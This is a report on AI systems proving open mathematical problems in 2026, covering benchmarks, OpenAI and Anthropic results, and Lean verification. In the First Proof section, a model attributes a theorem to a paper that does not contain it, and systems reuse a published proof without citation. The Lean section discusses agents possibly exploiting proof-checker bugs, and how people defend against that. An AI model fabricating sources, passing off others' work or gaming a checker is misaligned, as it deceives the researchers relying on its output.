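The label "open" on the Erdős problems site is weak evidence that a problem is hard. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 on the list, explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that it roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives examples from January 2026, when GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several listed problems. One of them, number 397, had appeared in China's 2012 olympiad team selection test. Number 728 really was open, but it was minor, and known methods were enough to solve it.

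That month Google DeepMind reported a more systematic attempt. Its researchers ran a Gemini-based system on 700 problems that the site listed as open, and settled 13 of them. For five, the system produced apparently new solutions, and for the other eight it found existing ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* counts four autonomous solutions instead of five. On either count, the system found new solutions to fewer than 1% of the problems. Most of the 13 were listed as open only because nobody had connected an existing solution to the list. The same confusion caused the row over OpenAI's announcement in October 2025.

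A single experiment can produce several different counts of solved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses a program that searched for Lean proofs of 353 statements based on Erdős problems and resolved nine. Some of the nine were parts or variants of the same problem, so they covered only seven problems, of which four now count as unambiguously solved.

Terence Tao, who keeps a public record of AI contributions to the list, has warned against comparing raw counts of solved problems. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, he explained why the evidence on AI and research mathematics was still weak. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows how many problems the models tried. They often don't disclose the cost or how much mathematicians guided the model. It can also be unclear how much of a solution already existed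 in the literature. Bloom had criticized using his list as a benchmark, because the problems vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort people have put into them.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture that Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles with sides of length one gives five. Erdős conjectured that, as *n* grows, the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. OpenAI said the model had found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

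Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls the proof the first historically significant one to come from an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems, and within weeks they had substantially improved the result.

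The disproof is strong evidence that a model could do original research, but it doesn't show how often. Epoch AI points out that the most impressive results have come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other famous problems the model failed to solve.

According to Quanta Magazine, AI's greatest successes in mathematics have come from Erdős's problems. There are several plausible reasons. Many of the solved problems were obscure, and Adamczewski and Bloom say that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, describes models as adept at finding obscure references and tireless in looking for new uses for familiar methods. The unit distance disproof combined ideas from two distant fields, which is easier for a model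 trained on papers in both. Part of the explanation may also be that a convenient public list attracts attempts. If far more people try models on Erdős problems than on problems in, say, differential geometry, Erdős problems will dominate the successes even if models are equally good at both.

### Sixty-eight problems with a fixed budget

Bloom and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI then built a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to address most of the faults on Tao's list. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered the hardest and most interesting. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. He acknowledges that his selection is subjective. For example, seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairs all have different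 sums), a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom.

Each conjecture is a formal statement in Lean, and a model has to prove either the statement or its negation. A program called Comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement and relies on no extra assumptions. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works without human guidance or internet access, but it can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

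In the first results, published on 1 September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and two older OpenAI models solved none. Epoch AI also ran Astra again on many of the problems, and it solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. The other models had failed on both, so Astra's lead on these two problems doesn't look like luck, though the first results alone couldn't rule that out.

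Solving Problem 74 cost between $47 and $271. Bloom had chosen it as one of the hardest problems on the list, which suggests that even an expert cannot reliably predict which problems will be hard for a model.

With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra solved three more problems, including problem 1, the oldest on the list. Erdős dated it to 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Powers of two give a set of *n* numbers whose largest member is 2ⁿ⁻¹, or half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest member never falls below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and the best known construction had lowered it to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the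 fraction can be as small as one likes if the set is large enough.

Epoch AI excluded that solution from Astra's score after recalculating its cost as $405, which was over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had metered its spending at a cheaper model's rates and accidentally allowed it nearly twice the intended amount. The official run cost about $10,000 per solved problem. Across all attempts, which produced five solutions, the average was more than $44,000 per solution, and 172 attempts at 56 other problems produced no solutions.

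Requiring proofs in Lean probably lowers the scores. OpenAI's proof about unit distances was 18 pages long in ordinary language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had formalized. A model that found the same argument during the benchmark could easily have reached its spending limit before finishing the Lean version.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. This total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and many of them came from a single OpenAI release that month. It shows that at least a quarter of Bloom's hardest problems could be solved with methods that existed in autumn 2026. The rise from two to 17 does not mean that a model's score rose from 3% to 25%, because solutions from outside Epoch AI did not have to keep to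 its limits on money or attempts.

### First Proof

Nobody knew in advance whether current methods could solve any of Bloom's 68 problems. The First Proof project avoids this uncertainty by using questions that its contributors have solved but not published. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own work. Each was about the size of a lemma, a smaller result proved on the way to a larger one, and had a proof of no more than five pages. The organizers kept the proofs encrypted for a short time in February while anyone could try the questions.

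The February round has no official score because the organizers did not grade the answers. Mathematicians discussed them informally on a message board instead. According to the Harvard Department of Mathematics, some of the answers were nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell what the models had done without help. The rules banned mathematical input from people, but Scientific American reports that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues between a model and its users. OpenAI said that for some problems people had chosen the best of a few attempts, and admitted that its process was less clean than a controlled evaluation should be. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes the company as saying its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. The companies' internal systems did much better than their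 public models, according to Howlett, but people had helped in ways that make the two hard to compare.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for the June round. The organizers ran every system themselves on ten new questions with proofs of up to eight pages. They accepted only systems built on publicly available models and gave each one 24 hours with no human input. Thirty experts then refereed the answers, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning that a referee would trust a specialist to fix any errors without checking the correction. Nature called the round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

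The best system, ProofCouncil, came from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University. It is a scaffold that mainly uses GPT-5.5 Pro but can also call other models. It passed six of the ten questions and produced no answer to a seventh because of errors in OpenAI's service. GPT-5.5 Pro alone answered that question essentially flawlessly, so ProofCouncil would probably have passed it too. Reports therefore give its score as six or seven.

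One of the questions shows how much judgement the grading involved. Some positive weights add up to 1, and each is kept independently with probability *p*. The problem is to find the values of *p* for which the kept weights total at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights are. This fails for *p* = 0.6, because with two weights of one half both must be kept, which has a probability of only 0.36. Mathematicians suspect that it holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but the contributors could prove it only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, by linking the question to a known conjecture. ProofCouncil did not find this link, but it proved the claim for 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a second family of fractions that appears to be new. All three referees passed its answer, although it had proved a different result from the contributors'.

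The failures could be harder to spot than a wrong number. When asked to prove a theorem in geometry, GPT-5.5 Pro deduced it from an almost identical theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the question. That paper contains no such theorem. Three systems solved another question by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the question. Two of them never cited Schwartz's paper, although one reused its terminology and its labels for points, and the referees thought this would amount to plagiarism in a human author. The answers still passed because the organizers had decided not to reject a correct proof for poor citation alone.

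The time people needed to solve a question was a poor guide to whether the systems could solve it. A question in lattice theory took its two contributors four to five months of serious effort, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved it for $11. The geometry theorem took Larry Guth about two weeks of part-time work, and no system came close to proving it.

| Round | System | Main model | Passed, of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
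| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| June | GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| June | Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | – |
| October | Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
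| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

The third round, in October, allowed proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now marked correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, separately from writing and citation, with negative marks to discourage bluffing. An answer counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. In First Proof (2026), the organizers announced that ProofCouncil had answered nine of the ten questions correctly, and that at least one system had solved each question. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system, and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other entrants' scores. Siege left five questions unanswered, scoring zero on each, and got three of the other five right.

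Because each round uses ten new questions, a rise from five to seven for OpenAI's model alone could easily be chance. The fall in cost is clearer: the later model got two more answers right for less than a third of the price. Elaborate scaffolds had mixed results. ProofCouncil beat its main model in both rounds, but UCLA's system only matched GPT-5.5 Pro at 41 times the cost, and MerLean did worse than the model it was built on. (Momus had technical faults during its run, so its score of one may be too low.)

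Some weaknesses remained in October. Referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative marks for their writing. Tao calls First Proof an independent assessment in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). That is fair, although the organizers have taken unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Tao helped lead the UCLA team in June. Marking was anonymous and every referee report was published, so neither fact is likely to have influenced the scores.

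### Open problems that a program can check

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems in full in July 2026, after a pilot. Each of its roughly 50 problems requires a specific object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a very large whole number is similar, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them together. A mathematician proposes each problem, an editorial board that includes Bloom and Daniel Litt reviews it, and Epoch AI writes a program, called a verifier, that checks solutions without referees or Lean.

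The problems fall into four grades of importance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, even those in the lowest grade, "moderately interesting", must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have tried and failed to solve them. The highest grade is for results that most mathematicians would want to hear about, whatever their field.

This format excludes most of mathematics, because open problems usually ask for a proof that something is always true. It also makes failure hard to interpret, because a verifier can confirm that an object works but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. One problem amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which may be true. Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. Epoch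 AI removed two problems in July because their verifiers could not identify correct solutions reliably enough.

Models do not get a percentage score. Epoch AI runs the leading models four times on each problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per run, and counts a solution once a mathematician has confirmed it. It then retires the problem, because a later solution would not be a discovery. This keeps the remaining problems open, but the test records only the first solution to each problem and can't rank two models that could both have solved it. OpenAI is the only organization to have bought access to the verifiers, which lets it check as many attempts as it likes. Epoch AI developed and owns this benchmark itself, unlike the original FrontierMath.

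### How the choice of problems shapes the score

| | FrontierMath Erdős | First Proof, October | FrontierMath: Open Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 68 conjectures chosen by one expert | 10 solved but unpublished questions from mathematicians | About 50 problems proposed by mathematicians and reviewed by a board |
| Solvable? | Almost certainly, since a disproof counts | Yes | Probably 60–90% of them |
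| Grading | Lean | Expert referees | A separate program for each problem, then a mathematician |
| Human help | None in official runs | None | None in Epoch AI's runs; outsiders may submit solutions |
| Limit per run | $300 and 72 hours per problem | 24 hours for all ten, no spending limit | One million output tokens |
| Best official result | 3% in September | 9 of 10 | No percentage |

GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on Bloom's 68 Erdős problems and 70% on First Proof within a few weeks. The need to write Lean proofs explains some of this gap, but most of it probably comes from the difficulty of the problems. No mathematician had solved any of Bloom's 68, while contributors to First Proof had already found a short proof for every question.

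First Proof also filters its questions. Before the June round, contributors tried candidate questions on several models, including versions of GPT-5.5 less powerful than Pro, and none solved any of the ten that made the final set. The organizers dropped one candidate because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a search found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. This filtering removes the easiest lemmas, so ProofCouncil's six out of ten probably understates how often it could prove a lemma that a mathematician happened to need.

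Random sampling gives a better idea of how models do on ordinary research questions. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) picked 200 recent mathematics papers at random and took one conjecture from each. They gave the conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the unresolved ones to a stronger version of it, and gave what was left to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models produced 55 proofs and 70 counterexamples, about 84% of which passed a check by another copy of the same model. If those checks were right, the models resolved around half of the conjectures. The first pass produced 82 of the 125 candidate solutions, typically for about a dollar per conjecture.

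No expert checked these solutions, and a model may miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself, so the true figure could be well below half. Some of the counterexamples relied on careless wording. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another gave a graph with one point as a counterexample. The people who made the conjectures would presumably have ruled out such cases if they had thought of them.

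Other collections of open problems fall between these extremes. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved an average of 14% of 82 problems in mathematics and theoretical physics. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) dropped one problem because its answer was already in the literature, as had happened on Bloom's list. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a broad survey of published claims, is also biased towards well-known lists, as the open problems in its sample overlap substantially with the Erdős collection. The survey does not present its sample as a definitive count of what AI has solved.

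All these tests start with a question that a mathematician has already asked. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues think finding good conjectures and definitions is at least as important as proving results, but have no concrete proposal for testing whether a system can do it. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Litt as saying that, in his own research, discovering what the crucial lemmas should say is often much harder than proving them. First Proof supplies the lemma, so a system can score nine out of ten without having to work out what the lemma should say.

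## Famous open problems: from OpenAI's 372 results to the Riemann hypothesis

The questions in First Proof concern lemmas that few people outside one specialty would recognize. Between July and November 2026, AI systems also settled problems that mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. Two of them, one on fluid flow and one on prime numbers, are among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

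These results are evidence of ability, but they don't form a benchmark, because nobody fixed the problems, the budget or the scoring in advance. The strength of the evidence depends on what a system proved, who checked the proof, what people contributed and how many other problems the system tried.

| 2026 | Result | People's part | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | A mathematician worked with Claude Fable 5 | – | – |
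| August | Ten results from OpenAI | – | – | About $2,000 of tokens |
| September | Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up" | Mathematicians coordinated the agents | Lean | At least $10 million |
| October | Results on 372 open problems | One prompt to one agent, in most cases | Complete Lean proofs for 42% at release | Very roughly $100–1,000 each |
| October | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | – | By computer, then five outside experts | – |
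| November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge chose the approach | Lean and several independent checkers | – |

### July to September

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was that a map made of polynomials has an inverse made of polynomials if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much the map stretches area near each point. For example, the map that takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x* − *y*², *y*) undoes it. Bespoke Labs' *ConjectureBench* reports that a mathematician working with Claude Fable 5 found a polynomial map that has a constant nonzero determinant but no polynomial inverse.

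A computer algebra program is enough to check such a counterexample, without Lean or a panel of experts. The program can calculate the determinant, and two different inputs with the same output prove that the map has no inverse. It is much harder to tell how much of the idea came from the mathematician and how much from the model. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It refused to count one result because an author said that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear".

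At about the same time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 proved another old conjecture, the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link holds two parts together, some collection of closed loops uses every link exactly twice. In the network formed by the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces do this, because each edge borders two faces. GPT-5.6 had to prove this for all such networks rather than search for a single object.

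In August OpenAI published ten results that had used about $2,000 worth of tokens. This shows that a success can be cheap, but not how often the system succeeds. Ten successes in twelve attempts would imply a much more reliable system than ten in a thousand.

The Navier–Stokes result was far more expensive. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that blow-up can happen, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls the theorem "forced blowup", meaning that an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force if it is smooth, but a forced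 example doesn't settle whether blow-up can happen without one.

Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The article puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise.

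Other people were close to a solution too. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his dealings with OpenAI and his progress with Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later proved the Riemann hypothesis. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge had built on a research programme started by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster and Alpöge then clashed with OpenAI, according to *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026). Specialists already had a promising approach, so the result is weak evidence of how the agents would do on a problem where people had made no progress.

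### 372 results from 4,000 attempts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard one (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P and NP differ). Another is a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other results from the release, so an error in either would affect it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu describes opening the group theory section and finding almost all the major open problems in the field.

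Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing power. The September experiment, by contrast, used thousands of agents.

OpenAI also disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it got a publishable result on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The full solutions, roughly 234, make up about 6% of the problems tried.

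A success rate of 6% or 9% depends on the list of problems as much as on the model. Other tests on open problems have produced rates from 3% to about half, depending on how the testers chose the problems. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. Nobody outside the company knows how it chose the 4,000 problems, and the same model would have had a higher rate if OpenAI had left out the most hopeless ones. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians in the Proofs and Prompts collection, complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither how it selected the problems nor how often it failed. The second complaint is only partly right, since the total number of attempts is public, but readers can't tell from one total which fields or kinds of problem the model failed on.

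The 9% success rate also depends on the three-hour limit, which is very little time for a major open problem. Some of the failures might have become successes with a tenth of the resources used in September. The rate is therefore best read as what the model could do quickly, and it probably understates what the model could do with unlimited resources.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing, not counting failed attempts. Each result required nearly 11 attempts, so if failures cost as much as successes, the cost per result rises to between about $1,100 and $11,000. That is in the same range as the $10,000 per solved problem that Epoch AI recorded on Bloom's Erdős problems, and still less than most universities would pay a researcher for a few months.

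OpenAI lists its work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function as an exception to the quick procedure and has not said how much computing it took. Only ten of the proofs in the release come with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't easily tell how many other exceptions there were or how much the wording of the prompts helped.

On 26 October OpenAI released another proof, about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a proof that it makes mathematical sense. OpenAI's computer-checked proof established that the pure theory, without matter, is well defined in four dimensions. The Millennium Prize problem also requires proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. That part was still open in late November.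 Five outside experts accepted the existence proof in November but said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

### What a Lean certificate establishes

Referees can't read hundreds of long papers in a few weeks, so confidence in the autumn's results depends heavily on Lean. A proof in Lean may use thousands of shortcuts, which the software expands into elementary logical steps. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If another part of Lean has a bug, the kernel should still reject a bad proof, but a bug in the kernel could let one through.

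In 2026, some mathematicians feared that an AI agent might exploit a bug in a proof checker instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that people found several in the Lean kernel and similar proof checkers. Breitner has not seen an agent exploit one without instructions. The usual precaution is to have several independently written programs check the same proof. Breitner also wrote a new checker, con-leche, and formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof.

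Extra checkers don't help with Lean's other weakness, that it may certify the wrong theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version that looks right and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

An expert can spot the problem with zero in seconds, but many modern statements are much longer. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, takes over 10,000 lines, because Lean's main mathematical library doesn't yet contain the concepts. The company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post reports that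 its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is the proof itself, since a mistake in one of them would probably have made the theorem false.

The Lean proofs for OpenAI's October release covered less than many readers assumed. By mid-November, 290 of the theorems had Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for the paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, proves an impressive corollary but not the main result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and had apparently published some formalizations before they were complete.

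OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error. None of them had Lean code, and a wrong sign is the sort of mistake Lean catches. Leech and colleagues counted repairs to 14 other proofs within days of the release, and consider such repairs normal for research at this level.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function extends the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of *s*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only on the line where *s* has a real part of 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a simple formula.

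One of OpenAI's October papers had excluded all zeros with a real part above 7/8, a region where earlier work had excluded at most a sliver. Leaving aside slower-growing factors, this limits the error in the estimated number of primes below *x* to about *x*^(7/8), while the full hypothesis lowers the limit to about *x*^(1/2). For the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, the October result allows an error of about 10²¹, and the Riemann hypothesis allows one of about 10¹². Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving the weaker result without also proving the full hypothesis.

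Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which govern how primes are distributed among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on.

An outline by independent readers, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two more familiar steps. The estimate sets an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes throughout ranges from *Y* to *Y*^(3/2), for arbitrarily large values of *Y*. A zero to the right of the critical line would contradict this limit, and a known symmetry of the zeta function pairs any zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on either side.

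Alpöge had planned to work on the problem since his student days, and he chose to combine two ideas that had already worked in a simpler setting. He steered the search to a suitable version of the problem, after which, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He has little mastery of some of the advanced tools in the proof and released it before he fully understood it. Much of the hardest mathematics came from Claude, which did more than fill in routine details for an expert. But because Alpöge chose the approach and guided the search, the result doesn't show that Claude could have proved the hypothesis alone.

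It took about a day to establish that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it on 21 November, after checking four things:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Here the volunteers had an advantage, because the statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
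2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found an exact match.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers, including con-leche. They worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

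The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Checking the axioms matters because an author could otherwise add the conclusion, or something equivalent, as an extra assumption. A second kernel then checked the roughly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results that the theorems use, and found no errors.

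Few mathematical results have been checked so thoroughly so quickly. This was possible partly because the Riemann hypothesis, unlike the Hodge conjecture, is easy to state with concepts already in the library.

### Counting from a fixed list

A company that announces its own successes chooses which problems to mention. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) avoids this selection by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many of the top 100 have been solved. Of these, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent pace was about 16 times as fast.

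Papers mention a problem often when its field is large or when many other results depend on it, so this ranking measures fame more than difficulty. The 32% also combines solutions by AI systems with solutions by people who had a lot of help from AI, so it isn't a score for any particular model. But no AI company drew up the list, and the same method covers the decades before AI, which gives a fair baseline.

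Another ranking gave a similar impression earlier in the autumn. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having language models judge which of two is more important. Leech and colleagues found apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 in OpenAI's October release alone. The judges include OpenAI's own models, and nobody knows whether language models favour the kinds of problem they are good at, so this count deserves less weight than one based on decades of human citations.

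The December analysis also found that, among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. The share was similar in OpenAI's October release, at 78 of 372 results (21%). Any advantage the models have therefore extends to general proofs, contrary to the common explanation that they are mainly good at finding counterexamples. That explanation was plausible in the summer, when a model's best-known achievements were its disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian counterexample, because a counterexample needs only one object and a machine can try a great many.

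### What the Clay prizes reward

By December 2026 people and machines had settled two more Millennium Prize problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had paid nobody for either, which is consistent with its rules. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* explains that a solution has to appear in a refereed journal or its equivalent, survive for at least two years and win broad acceptance before a committee considers it. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002, and the Institute awarded the prize in 2010. Since Alpöge had published only code by early December, the prize for the Riemann hypothesis cannot be awarded before the end of 2028.

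The Clay Mathematics Institute wants more than a correct proof. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, accepts that the rules come from a time when computer verification was far less developed, but defends their principles, which it describes as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". These two requirements used to be met together, because referees had to understand a long proof before they could accept it. Now that Lean can check proofs, mathematicians can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why.

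The statement doesn't specify who would receive the money, and the Institute's president, Martin Bridson, hasn't said. Geekweek Interia's *Wielkie odkrycie matematyczne z udziałem AI. Kto zgarnie milion dolarów?* (2026) reports that the Institute doesn't yet know. OpenAI has said that it won't seek the prize for Navier–Stokes. On the social network Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a rule that lets the Institute include earlier researchers if a solution depends crucially on their work, and imagined the whole prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Perelman's case is a precedent of sorts, since he refused his prize partly because the Institute had not shared it with Richard Hamilton, whose methods he had used.

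A prize is therefore a slow and indirect measure of AI's ability. If the Institute pays for the Riemann proof in 2030, it will have confirmed that mathematicians understand the argument and agree on who deserves credit. Claude's ability was already clear on 21 November 2026, except for how much it could have done without Alpöge.

### Proof and understanding

Many mathematicians reacted to these results by saying that proofs are only part of their subject. Nicholas Williams wrote in the Proofs and Prompts collection that the end goal must always be human understanding. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* stresses the importance of definitions, as First Proof's organizers do, and gives one of his own papers as an example. He thinks its real innovation was two definitions, which made the main theorem possible and which other people later used. On this view, a company that solves 372 problems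 has produced many facts but perhaps not much mathematics. Brumfiel found mathematicians who said they had so far learned little from the Navier–Stokes solution.

Some went further and objected to the release itself. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics said that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Wilton argued that open problems are a shared resource that gives a field long-term goals and a way to measure progress, and that releasing hundreds of solutions at once could destroy much of that structure.

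In a blog post, *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) replies to the objectors that it is untenable to say companies should leave open problems alone. He argues that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, including a company that mathematicians dislike. Holding back would protect mathematicians' careers, he says, but nobody has explained how it would serve the public. Such restraint would also be impossible to enforce once ordinary subscribers could use models this strong.

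Aaronson still thinks understanding matters. He knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expects that people who understood the new ideas in them could do many new things. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central, unless people are content to leave the understanding and the applications to AI too. That possibility weakens the objection, because if a model can also explain a proof and apply its ideas, understanding becomes another ability to test rather than something only humans will ever have.

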